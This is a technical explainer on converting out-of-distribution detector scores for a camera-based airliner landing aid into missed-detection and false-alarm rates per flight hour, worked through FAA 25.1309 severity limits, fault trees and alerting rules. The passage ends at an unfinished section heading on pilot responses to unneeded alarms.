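# Converting out-of-distribution detector scores into false alarm and missed detection rates per flight hour

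## What a detector reports and what a safety assessment asks

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that runs alongside a machine-learning model and scores how different each input looks from the model's training data. It is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs, because a neural network normally still returns an answer to them, often a confident one. Camera-based landing is a well-studied use in aviation. A network finds the runway in each image from a forward-looking camera, other software calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's location in the image, and a detector flags images on which the network may be unreliable.

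Researchers usually grade out-of-distribution detectors by the proportion of test images they sort correctly. Aviation authorities want to know how often a particular bad event will happen per hour of flight. Converting the proportion into an hourly rate requires facts about the aircraft and its operation that no image test set contains.

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a landing aid that the Swiss company Daedalean studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The aid, whose design included an OOD detector, flew eighteen approaches in Florida in March 2021. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) assessed the hazards of a hypothetical system that uses cameras to line an aircraft up with the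 runway centre after touchdown. They argue that analysing a model in isolation is not enough, because its accuracy, robustness and training data have to be connected to hazards at the level of the whole system. They also warn that existing certification standards may not be adequate for this.

A smaller, invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose an airliner has a camera-based landing aid that processes 10 frames per second and runs for the last 3 minutes of each approach, or 1,800 frames per approach. Each flight has one approach and lasts 2 hours on average. A monitor withdraws the aid's guidance when it raises an alarm. "Monitor" here means the detector, its threshold, any filtering over time, and the action that follows an alarm, taken together.

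### From scores to error rates

The score can come from simple image properties. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a runway-finding network on 6,410 synthetic landing images and built a detector from four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a statistical distribution to each property over the training images and marked the extremes, such as the outermost 1 percent. The detector flags any image with at least one property in its extreme range.

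Other monitors use the network's output. The one in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) computes a residual, a measure of how badly the predicted runway points fit together. On ordinary images, the residual closely followed its theoretical distribution. The paper then tests whether the residual can separate bad predictions from good ones by shifting the predicted points 184 metres in front of their true positions.

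Whatever the score measures, it becomes a decision only when somebody picks a threshold. The detector flags a frame whose score lies above the threshold and passes the rest. Take ten images, five ordinary and five OOD, with these scores:

- Ordinary: 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45, 0.60
- OOD: 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90

At a threshold of 0.50, the detector correctly flags four of the OOD images (true positives) and misses the one with a score of 0.40 (a false negative). It wrongly flags the ordinary image with a score of 0.60 (a false positive) and correctly leaves the other four ordinary images unflagged (true negatives).

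Two rates follow from the four counts. *Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that the detector flags: true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives, here 4/5. The *false positive rate* is the share of ordinary images that it flags: false positives divided by false positives plus true negatives, here 1/5. Both depend on the threshold, as the formulas in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) make explicit by writing every count as a function of it. Moving the threshold over the ten images gives this:

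| Threshold | OOD images flagged | Ordinary images flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.15 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 100% | 60% |

Plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) describes the area under this curve, the AUROC, as the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. With OOD as the positive class, the ten images make 25 pairs of one OOD and one ordinary image. The OOD image scores higher in all but two of them, where the OOD image at 0.40 is paired with the ordinary images at 0.45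 and 0.60. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores at random has about 0.5.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives 95 percent recall. With five OOD images, recall changes in steps of 20 percentage points, so reaching 95 percent requires catching all five. The detector first does this at a threshold of 0.35, where it also flags two of the five ordinary images, so FPR95 is 40 percent. Many papers, including the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), treat the ordinary images as the positive class instead of the OOD images, so their FPR95 is a different quantity.

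AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD images are, which suits benchmarks but is awkward for safety work. Adding five hundred ordinary images with the same spread of scores would change neither number. When a benchmark metric does depend on the proportion of OOD images, researchers tend to assume a convenient one. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* also uses a "detection error" that averages the two error rates, assuming that ordinary and OOD images are equally likely. That assumption does not fit airline operations, because no airline flies half its approaches in conditions missing from the training data.

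A second mismatch is that a detector flags unusual images, but the danger to a landing comes from wrong outputs. A *dangerous error* is a model output wrong enough to cause or contribute to harm at the level of the aircraft if it is used. The safety definitions of missed detection and false alarm are based on these errors and don't depend on whether the image resembles the training data. A *missed detection* is a dangerous error that the monitor does not flag in time, and a *false alarm* is an alarm that comes while the model's output was safe to use.

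The results of Dario and colleagues suggest how much detecting OOD inputs can differ from detecting the network's mistakes. They tested on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had never seen, some of them taken from outside the approach path for which they had designed the system. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images, made up of 4.1 percent that the OOD detector rejected and 16.1 percent that it let through. The detector also rejected another 15.0 percent of the images, on which the network was right. It therefore rejected about 20 percent of the images the network got wrong and about 19 percent of those it got right, so on this test set a rejection gave almost no information about whether the network had made a mistake.

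The detector worked as an OOD detector should, flagging every picture to which the researchers had added medium or heavy random noise. The network was still right on 40 percent of the pictures with medium noise. The researchers chose a simple detector to illustrate the principle, and better ones exist. Still, Dario and colleagues judged that none of their monitors achieved high enough availability for deployment in a safety-critical system.

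Errors can also occur on images that look normal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes the case where an image looks valid at the pixel level and the network returns a confident number, but the internal features it normally relies on are absent. A detector that examines only the image cannot catch this.

### Failure conditions and flight hours

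The governing US rule for large airliners is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). Its current text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that took effect in September 2024. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), issued in August 2024 as advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, describes one acceptable way to comply.

The assessment covers *failure conditions*. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in and around it that one or more failures or errors have led to, considered together with the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events. A detector missing a single frame is not itself a failure condition. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed conditions such as erroneous guidance while landing and loss of the guidance function, both with no indication to the crew. The invented aid has two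 failure conditions of obvious interest: the crew or autopilot follows dangerous guidance because the monitor raised no alarm, and the monitor takes away good guidance.

An analyst does not need to understand every weight in a neural network to list its possible failures. The FAA makes a similar point about systems that predict windshear. Their software may be complex, but their possible failures can be reduced to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict.

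The analyst then assigns each failure condition a severity, and the severity fixes how often the condition may occur. The rule itself expresses the permitted frequency in words. An extremely remote condition, for example, may occur a few times in the total life of all airplanes of a type. The numbers appear in the advisory circular:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
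|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins, slight increase in crew workload | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins or increase in workload, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
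| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

Conditions with no safety effect have no probability requirement, and the FAA does not require a numerical analysis for minor conditions. Because the other limits are given as "on the order of" a value, the FAA would consider probabilities that exceed that value by up to a factor of two for remote conditions and three for the two rarer classes.

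The FAA defines *average probability per flight hour*, the unit in the last column, as the number of times the failure condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. In practice, analysts calculate the probability that the condition occurs during a flight of average length and divide it by that length in hours. If the probability changes from one flight to the next, as it does when a hidden fault can persist, they average it over many flights before dividing. If a condition occurs on one flight in a million and the average flight lasts 2 hours, the result is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

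A hypothetical fleet of 500 airplanes, each flying 60,000 hours for a total of 30 million, illustrates the scale of these rates. A condition with a rate of 10⁻³ per hour would occur about 60 times in the life of each airplane. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, it would occur about 300 times across the fleet, which averages less than once per airplane. At 10⁻⁷, it would occur about three times across the fleet. At 10⁻⁹, the expected number is 0.03, so most such fleets would retire without any occurrences.

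The strictest number, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, comes from a rough calculation made for the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA, the British authority estimated that severe accidents occurred about once per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. It then assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the rate equally among them. The 10⁻⁹ limit therefore applies to each condition separately. Meeting it is not sufficient, because the FAA treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement and does not allow any single failure to result in a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be.

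A probability per hour may not suit a neural network at all. The FAA addresses design errors in complex systems through development assurance, a disciplined, documented process of development and checking, and reserves failure rates for components that break. A typical trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so in that sense it never fails at random.

But the light, the weather and the runway in front of the camera vary from flight to flight, and a network that fails in one kind of light will fail about as often as that light occurs. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) take broadly this approach in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. They treat the network as a black box and aim to estimate its probability of failure over the conditions in which it will operate, in their expected proportions. They add that the European regulator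 considers such an estimate necessary but not sufficient. In an illustrative hazard table, they class "runway not detected" as major and require a probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach, rather than per flight hour. The FAA also has a separate rule for failure conditions that arise only in one phase of flight.

### From a proportion to a rate

An AUROC of 0.92 is a statement about pairs of images, and a false positive rate of 5 percent is a statement about images in a test set. Neither has time in it. To reach events per flight hour an analyst has to supply at least the following:

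- **A threshold.** AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas an aircraft flies with one, so the conversion has to start from the recall and false positive rate at that setting.
- **A frame rate.** The aid takes 10 decisions per second. At 30 frames per second the same detector would have three times as many occasions to be wrong, though not necessarily three times as many alarms.
- **The dependence between frames.** A picture taken a tenth of a second after another shows nearly the same scene and tends to get nearly the same score.
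- **The exposure time.** The aid runs for 3 minutes of a 2-hour flight. An hour of its operation therefore corresponds to 20 approaches and 40 flight hours.
- **How often dangerous conditions occur.** A recall of 95 percent leaves 5 percent of OOD frames without a flag, but 5 percent of how many? When a system protects against an event, the FAA wants its reliability considered together with the probability of the event. The agency publishes accepted probabilities for some conditions, such as a crosswind above 20 knots at takeoff or landing (3 × 10⁻³ per flight on the newer data). The list has no entry for glare from a low sun or dirt on a lens.
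- **What an alarm does.** An amber light and a withdrawal of guidance at 200 feet have different consequences, and so belong to different failure conditions.

Multiplying the fraction of frames a detector flags by a frame count is not enough to give an hourly rate, because the result depends on whether we count hours of operation or hours of flight. Suppose the detector, at its chosen threshold, flags 5 percent of ordinary frames. An approach has 1,800 frames, so the detector flags 1,800 × 0.05 = 90 of them. Over a 2-hour flight, that is 45 flagged frames per flight hour. In an hour of operation, however, the aid processes 36,000 frames, and 5 percent of those is 1,800 flagged frames. The rate per hour of operation is therefore 40 times the rate per flight hour.

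Both figures count frames rather than alarms, which are what the crew experiences. If the monitor withdraws the guidance and does not restore it, there can be at most one withdrawal per approach, or 0.5 per flight hour, however many frames the detector flags. A designer may also require several flagged frames before the monitor raises an alarm. Some flags may be justified, because an alarm on an ordinary-looking frame is not false if the network made a dangerous error on that frame.

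The average of 90 flagged frames per approach also does not show how the flags are distributed. They might be scattered over every approach. Or, since neighbouring frames resemble each other, one approach in twenty might have a flag on all 1,800 frames and the rest might have none. If the monitor alarms on a single flagged frame, the crew loses guidance on every flight in the first case and on one flight in twenty in the second. The same 5 percent flag rate therefore produces either 0.5 or 0.025 withdrawals of guidance per flight hour.

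## Setting the missed-detection target from the failure condition

The permitted missed-detection rate for a monitor depends on how a missed dangerous error would affect the aircraft. The calculation starts from the permitted rate of the resulting failure condition and works back to the missed-detection rate. This requires the probability that the network makes a dangerous error, but aircraft certification does not normally assign failure probabilities to software.

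### Whether a trained network can have a failure probability

When analysts assess hardware, they divide the permitted probability of a failure condition among the parts that could cause it, so a sensor or a power supply gets its own limit. Software instead gets a *development assurance level*, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the program. The level rises with the severity of the harm the program could cause. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the industry's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities because their purpose is to find and correct mistakes. The FAA similarly defines a mistake in requirements, design or implementation as an error, which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure.

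Like Durand and colleagues, Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, locates the randomness in the inputs rather than in the network. The network's probability of failure is then a sum over every input *x* that it could receive:

P(failure) = Σₓ 1(x) × Pr(x)

Pr(x) is the relative frequency of input *x* in operation. The term 1(x) equals 1 if the network's answer to *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the sum is the total frequency of the inputs that the network gets wrong.

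A network's probability of failure depends on where and when it flies, so a supplier cannot quote the number without stating those conditions. Suppose a network can receive only four images: the runway in clear light (70 percent of the time), under cloud (20 percent), in haze (9 percent), and with a low sun reflecting off wet tarmac (1 percent). If the network is wrong only on the wet-tarmac image, its probability of failure is 0.01. At an airport where that image arrives 3 percent of the time, the probability is 0.03.

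Pai also proves that, for a network that sorts inputs into two classes, this probability equals the *generalization error*, the expected share of wrong answers on inputs drawn from the operation. An error rate on test images estimates this error if each kind of image is as common in the test set as in service.

Pai raises and answers several objections to using such a number in a safety assessment. One is that recommended industry practice puts only hardware failures at the bottom of a fault tree, the diagram analysts use to combine the causes of a failure condition. Pai replies that the arithmetic works with any probability, and that the tree here sets requirements, which engineers must verify by other means.

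A harder objection is that Pai's calculation for a runway-sign detector treats successive video images as independent, when they are not. Pai concedes this and answers that engineers must test the finished system on realistic, correlated images. That is a good answer for verification but a less convincing one for the requirement itself, which could be too lenient because a network might meet it image by image and still miss whole signs.

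The frequencies can also change, such as when an airline adds a route. Pai accepts that the probability stays constant only while the input distribution does.

OOD inputs make the frequencies even harder to estimate. The sum needs a frequency for every input, and developers are least likely to know the frequency of an input unlike anything in their data. Pai's remedy is to include abnormal inputs in the description of the operating conditions from the start. This works for conditions that someone can list and count, such as glare or haze, but not for conditions that nobody thought of.

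The FAA offers its probability values only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and does not accept a calculated number if experience indicates that the condition can occur. Glare seems to be statistically controllable because its frequency can be measured, but this is less clear for a gap in a network's training. The case for a failure probability is therefore strongest when it supplements a development assurance level, and Pai expects regulators to require both.

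In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes relating safety objectives to a model's performance metrics. According to Pai, the paper does not explain how to derive requirements from an objective, which metrics to use or what values to accept. EASA asks for a link between objectives and metrics in a provision of its guidance, and *AI Safety* (2025), a paper for the European Rotorcraft Forum, responds by connecting a two-class classifier's metrics to its failure modes.

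The guidance is still changing. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, and EASA (2026) later released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. In a summary of its approach for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) asked for "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment" but gave no numerical method for making one.

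### Building the fault tree

An analyst builds a fault tree by starting from the failure condition and working down to its causes. Where several events must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones. Where any one of several causes is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when all of them are small.

For the landing aid, the failure condition is undetected misleading guidance, which means the aid gives dangerously wrong guidance and the monitor raises no alarm in time. Suppose the analyst classes it as hazardous because other instruments and the pilots' own view of the runway leave some margin. If the airplane were landing itself in fog, the same error could cause a crash, and the analyst would class the condition as catastrophic. The tree has no factor for the chance that the pilots notice the error, because the FAA does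 not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors.

An *encounter* is one continuous exposure to a condition that can cause dangerous errors, such as glare from a low sun, however many frames it lasts. With the vertical bar read as "given", the tree is:

P(hazard per approach) = P(encounter) × P(dangerous error | encounter) × P(monitor silent | dangerous error) + P(undetected dangerous error on ordinary inputs)

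If several conditions can mislead the network, each gets its own product of three terms, and all of them count towards the same limit.

The tree gives a probability per approach, whereas the limit for a hazardous condition is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. If a condition arises only in one phase of flight, the FAA requires the analyst to judge the risk in that phase, without averaging it over hours of cruise when the aid is off. The analyst therefore divides the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts. With one approach per flight, this allows a probability of 10⁻⁷ per approach. Dividing by the full length of a 2-hour flight would allow 2 × 10⁻⁷.

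MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, whose author helped write the latest edition of the industry's safety assessment standard, criticizes the one-hour rule. It argues that the purpose of dividing by flight length is to let one limit apply equally to airplanes with long and short flights, so it should not matter when in the flight the risk arises. It also objects that the rule makes the FAA inconsistent with EASA. The two approaches differ by a factor of two for the landing aid, and would differ by a factor of ten for an airplane whose flights average 10 hours.

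Suppose that one approach in a hundred includes an encounter with glare and that the network makes a dangerous error in a tenth of those encounters. Both numbers are invented, and estimating real ones is a separate task. Glare then causes a dangerous error on 10⁻² × 0.1 = 10⁻³ of approaches. If we ignore errors on ordinary inputs for now, the monitor can miss at most 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ of these dangerous errors, or one in 10,000.

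A monitor with 95 percent recall misses one in 20. The hazard then occurs on 10⁻³ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches, which is 500 times the target. Over its life, the hypothetical fleet of 500 airplanes would make 15 million approaches, with an expected 750 cases of undetected misleading guidance, compared with 1.5 at the target rate.

Benchmark recall is measured on OOD images rather than dangerous errors, so the monitor's real miss rate could be higher or lower, but a factor of 500 is a large gap to close.

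The severity class has a large effect on the target. With the same glare and the same network, it changes like this:

| Severity | Allowed per approach | Dangerous errors the monitor may miss | Result with 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | All of them | 1/20 of the limit |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 | 5 times the limit |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 | 500 times the limit |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50,000 times the limit |

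Even for a major condition, a monitor with 95 percent recall would fall short by more than the factor of two or three that the FAA tolerates around its limits. For a minor condition, the aid would not need a monitor. The runway-sign detector that Pai studied falls into the minor class because it backs up pilots who are already looking for the signs.

The last term of the tree covers errors on ordinary inputs. An OOD detector is not designed to flag ordinary-looking images, so if the monitor contains only an OOD detector, the network's own error rate on these inputs has to meet the target. One dangerous error in a million ordinary approaches would contribute 10⁻⁶, ten times the whole allowance, and a better OOD detector would not reduce it. A monitor that also checks the network's output might catch such errors.

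### How much credit an analyst can take for rare conditions

The result of this calculation depends heavily on the figure of one approach in a hundred, and the FAA restricts when an analyst may use such a figure. The probability of encountering a condition that the airplane is designed to meet should usually be set to 1. The agency's examples include flying by instruments in cloud or poor visibility, and Category III operations, in which airplanes land in very low visibility.

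If the manufacturer designs the landing aid for use in fog, the analyst cannot multiply by the small share of approaches that take place in fog. The encounter probability is then 1, and if the network still has a 0.1 probability of making a dangerous error, the monitor could miss only one in a million of those errors. In practice the designer would have to improve the network instead. If the monitor misses 5 percent of dangerous errors, the network could make one on no more than two foggy approaches in a million.

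The monitor's missed-detection target changes by a factor of 100 depending on whether low sun counts as a condition the aid is designed for. This is a matter of judgement, but a regulator could reasonably decide that it does, because airliners land towards the setting sun every day.

For some other conditions, an applicant may use the FAA's accepted probabilities without justifying them. A tailwind above 10 knots at takeoff or landing has a probability of 3 × 10⁻³ per flight on the newer data, and a headwind above 25 knots has 5 × 10⁻³. Ordinary icing has a probability of 1. The FAA also lists conditions with no accepted data, such as air colder than −70 °C. For these, the applicant must justify any probability below 1.

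Glare has no entry, so an applicant can propose a figure supported by statistically valid data or service experience, and should get the authority's agreement early.

The entry for a flight condition that requires a stall warning shows how far a plausible figure can be from a measured one. The older value, attributed to in-service observation, is 10⁻² per flight. The newer one, from a Dutch study for the FAA, is 4 × 10⁻⁶, 2,500 times lower. For the landing aid, underestimating the encounter probability would be dangerous because the hazard rises in proportion to it. If glare were ten times as common as assumed, a monitor that just met its target would leave the hazard rate ten times too high.

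When such an assumption is critical and nobody can validate it, the FAA wants extra conservatism in the analysis or the design. The alternative is to show that the conclusion does not depend on the uncertain figure. That would be hard here because the target is proportional to that figure.

### When the network and the monitor share a weakness

Multiplying the three terms is valid only if each is conditional on the events in the terms before it. The last term must therefore be the probability that the monitor raises no alarm when the network has just made a dangerous error, which may differ considerably from the monitor's average miss rate on a set of OOD images.

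Suppose glare causes 999 of every 1,000 dangerous errors, and the monitor misses only one in 10,000 of those. The remaining error in each thousand comes from a film of dirt on the lens, which causes network errors but barely changes the detector's score, so the monitor misses every error of this kind. Its overall miss rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times the target, and about 90% of the misses come from dirt, which a test on glare would not reveal.

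The network and the detector can go wrong together in many ways. They usually use the same camera, and may run on the same processor and be trained on the same images. The FAA lists loss of power, design errors and sensors that feed several systems among the possible common causes of failure. It also warns analysts to check for dependence before they combine the probability of an outside condition with that of a system failure.

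The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Under the agency's definitions, a gap in a network's training is an error, but the wrong runway position it causes during flight is plausibly a malfunction, and therefore a failure.

Without demonstrated independence between the network and the monitor, the design can still be acceptable for a hazardous condition, but the analyst has to estimate how often the two fail together instead of multiplying two rates measured separately. For a catastrophic condition, no single failure is allowed to cause the condition, so a network and a monitor without demonstrated independence could not be the only protection, however good their test results.

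The FAA makes an exception when the failure matters only in an environmental condition that is extremely remote, meaning about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Glare on one approach in a hundred is far too common to qualify. A designer could instead add a check that does not depend on the camera, such as comparing the aid's position with satellite navigation.

### A monitor that has stopped working

So far we have assumed that the monitor is running but fails to recognise a dangerous error. It can also stop running without anyone noticing, for example because its software has frozen and keeps repeating an old low score.

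The FAA wants a system that warns of failures in another system to be as reliable as the seriousness of those failures requires. It also treats loss of the warning as a separate failure condition, which it classes as major unless the applicant shows otherwise. Similarly, for some protection systems without a backup, such as fire protection in a cargo compartment, the FAA says any single failure that disables the protection should meet the criteria for a major failure condition.

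The guidance is stricter when the safety argument relies on the crew responding to an indication. The applicant should then verify that the sensors and logic are sufficient to "always detect" the situation. This applies to the landing aid, since after an alarm the pilots must continue by other means or abandon the approach. Read literally, the wording does not allow even one miss in 10,000. That makes sense for a pressure switch, which engineers can test over its full range, but an OOD detector cannot meet the requirement in the same way. An applicant would probably need to agree an interpretation with the FAA.

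A monitor failure that nobody detects when it happens is a *latent failure*. When such a failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the applicant must eliminate it if practical and otherwise limit how long it can last. The applicant can do this by keeping the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time at or below 1/1000, or by showing that the failure cannot stay hidden for more than one flight. If neither elimination nor the 1/1000 limit is practical, the applicant must still minimise how long the failure is likely to last. The requirement does not apply if the system would meet its safety objective even with the latent failure present. The landing aid would not meet its objective, because without a monitor it gives undetected misleading guidance on one approach in a thousand.

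Meeting the 1/1000 limit is not enough for the landing aid. Suppose the monitor silently stops at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and mechanics check it every 100 flight hours. The product is exactly 1/1000. Averaged over the interval, the chance that the monitor is already dead on a given approach is half that, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplied by the 10⁻³ dangerous errors per approach, this gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the allowance for the whole failure condition. (For hidden failures like this one, MathPages calls the published averaging formula in the FAA's Appendix F incoherent, because it divides the probability for one unspecified flight by the number of flights instead of averaging over all of them.)

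An automatic test before each flight would solve most of the problem. A monitor failure could then go undetected for at most 2 hours before the approach. The probability that the monitor has failed by then is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which contributes 2 × 10⁻⁸ per approach. The test might feed the detector a stored image that it should flag. This would show that the detector is running, but not that it can recognise the glare on that evening's approach. Such a blind spot has existed since the detector was built, so it has no failure rate to multiply by an exposure time. It belongs in the third term of the tree and in the development assurance process.

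If the analyst classed the condition as catastrophic, a further limit would apply to any monitor that could remain inoperative for more than one flight. Assuming the monitor is inoperative, the remaining failure would have to be remote, on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A network that makes a dangerous error on one approach in a thousand would exceed that limit by a factor of 100.

All these branches draw on the same allowance of 10⁻⁷ per approach. One possible division is:

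| Cause of undetected misleading guidance | Share per approach | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Error in glare, working monitor stays silent | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Monitor misses at most 1 in 20,000 of these errors |
| Error in glare, monitor has stopped | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Monitor fails at most once per 100,000 hours and is tested before every flight |
| Error on ordinary inputs, monitor stays silent | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | At most 1 such event in 50 million approaches |
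| Faults in the camera, display and other equipment | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | Conventional reliability analysis |

The split is a design choice. A team with a very reliable network could give more of the allowance to the monitor, but the monitor could be allowed to miss as many as one dangerous error in 10,000 only if every other cause contributed nothing.

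## Setting the false-alarm budget

A monitor that raised an alarm on every approach would never miss a dangerous error, but it would make the landing aid useless. The designers therefore need a second limit, on how often the monitor may raise an alarm while the network's output is safe to use.

In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary recommendations for NASA, Brat and Pai (2023) ask developers to identify how a monitor can itself contribute to hazards and to include these contributions in the safety analysis of the whole system. A false alarm is one such contribution, and it is a failure condition separate from undetected misleading guidance, with its own severity and permitted frequency.

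### How much harm an unneeded alarm does

The severity of a false alarm depends on what happens after it. If the monitor only lights an amber message, the pilots compare the guidance with their other instruments and continue. If it withdraws the guidance, they have to continue by other means. If the airline's procedures then require a go-around, they abandon the landing, climb away and make another approach. The FAA regards a go-around as part of an airplane's normal operation, so in good weather it adds work without much danger.

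A false alarm that triggers an automatic takeover is more serious, because the airplane manoeuvres close to the ground for no reason. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists three basic requirements for systems that pull an aircraft away from the ground. The manoeuvre must not injure the pilot or damage the airframe, it must not lead to uncontrollable flight, and the pilot must be able to intervene.

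The severity of a false alarm depends on the weather as much as on the monitor's action. The FAA tells analysts to consider factors that make a failure worse, such as weather that reduces the crew's ability to cope, and factors that reduce its effects, such as another system that can do the same job. Suppose the monitor withdraws good guidance at 200 feet. On a clear evening the pilots can see the runway and land by eye, so the event is minor. In fog they have a few seconds to decide whether their other instruments are good enough to continue, and the extra workload could make the same event major.

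One plausible classification for the landing aid is:

| What the alarm does | Runway in sight | Low visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a message | No safety effect | Minor |
| Withdraws the guidance | Minor | Major |
| Forces a go-around | Minor | Major |
| Takes over the controls | Major | Hazardous |

As before, the limits per approach are about 10⁻³ for a minor condition (a reference value only), 10⁻⁵ for a major one and 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one.

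If a manufacturer designs the aid for fog, the monitor may withdraw good guidance on no more than one foggy approach in 100,000. As with missed detections, the rarity of fog does not justify a looser limit. Such a limit could be hardest to meet in fog. If the training data contain few foggy images, the detector will tend to give fog high scores whether or not the network works well in it.

### False alerts and nuisance alerts

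The FAA's rule on cockpit alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires designers to minimise the effects of both false and nuisance alerts, and to prevent any alert that is inappropriate or unnecessary (FAA, 2022). *Flightcrew Alerting* (FAA, 2010), an advisory circular that the agency lists as active, defines both terms. A *false alert* is an incorrect alert caused by a failure of the alerting system, including its sensor. A *nuisance alert* is one that is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances, even though the system is working as designed.

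An airport might repaint its runway with markings that don't appear in the training data. The network could still find the runway correctly, while the detector correctly gives the unusual image a high score and the monitor withdraws the guidance. Every component worked as designed, but the crew lost good guidance. The FAA calls this a nuisance alert. This report also counts it as a false alarm, because the model's output was safe to use.

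A perfect OOD detector can still exceed a false-alarm budget, because flagging a harmless OOD input is scored as a success on a benchmark but is a false alarm in operation. In the running example, one approach in a hundred includes glare, and the glare is harmless in nine-tenths of those encounters. A detector that flagged all glare and nothing else would raise an alarm on 10⁻² of approaches. The alarm would be unnecessary on 9 × 10⁻³ of approaches, nine times the 10⁻³ limit for a minor condition. To stay within that limit, the monitor would have to avoid raising an alarm in at least eight of every nine harmless encounters while still catching nearly all the harmful ones. It would therefore need to distinguish glare that causes network errors from glare that does not.

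Nearly all of an OOD detector's false alarms are likely to be nuisance alerts. A detector that flags 5 percent of ordinary frames is working as designed, because its designers chose a threshold that produces that rate. False alerts in the FAA's sense would come from faults, such as a bad memory chip that corrupts the scores. At the monitor failure rate assumed earlier, and with a test before each flight, such faults would affect at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches, hundreds of times fewer than harmless glare does. A hardware reliability analysis would therefore cover only a small part of the false-alarm problem.

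A manufacturer could argue that a nuisance alert is not a failure condition, because the FAA's definition requires a failure or an error somewhere in the chain and the system is working as designed. Only the alerting rule would then apply, and it sets no numerical limit. I doubt that argument would get far, because the alert affects the pilots in the same way however it is classified, and the FAA also wants the hazard assessment to consider how systems normally respond to unusual outside conditions. A threshold that removes guidance over fresh paint could also count as an error in the requirements.

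Read literally, the alerting rule conflicts with the "always detect" wording in the safety assessment guidance, because a detector whose scores overlap for safe and dangerous frames cannot both prevent every unnecessary alert and catch every dangerous error. The advisory circular is less strict. Under it, designers should avoid false and nuisance alerts "as much as possible" while still providing reliable alerts when the crew needs them.

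It also recommends *inhibiting* an alert, or blocking it before it appears, when the distraction or the crew's response could itself be hazardous. If the landing aid's alerts were inhibited for the last 10 seconds of a 3-minute approach, an obvious candidate for this, nothing would catch a dangerous error that began in those seconds. If errors are equally likely to begin at any time, this would happen on about 10⁻³ × 10/180 = 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches, more than 500 times the allowance for undetected misleading guidance. If false alarms are also spread evenly, the inhibit would remove only about 6 percent of them.

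### How pilots respond to alarms they do not need

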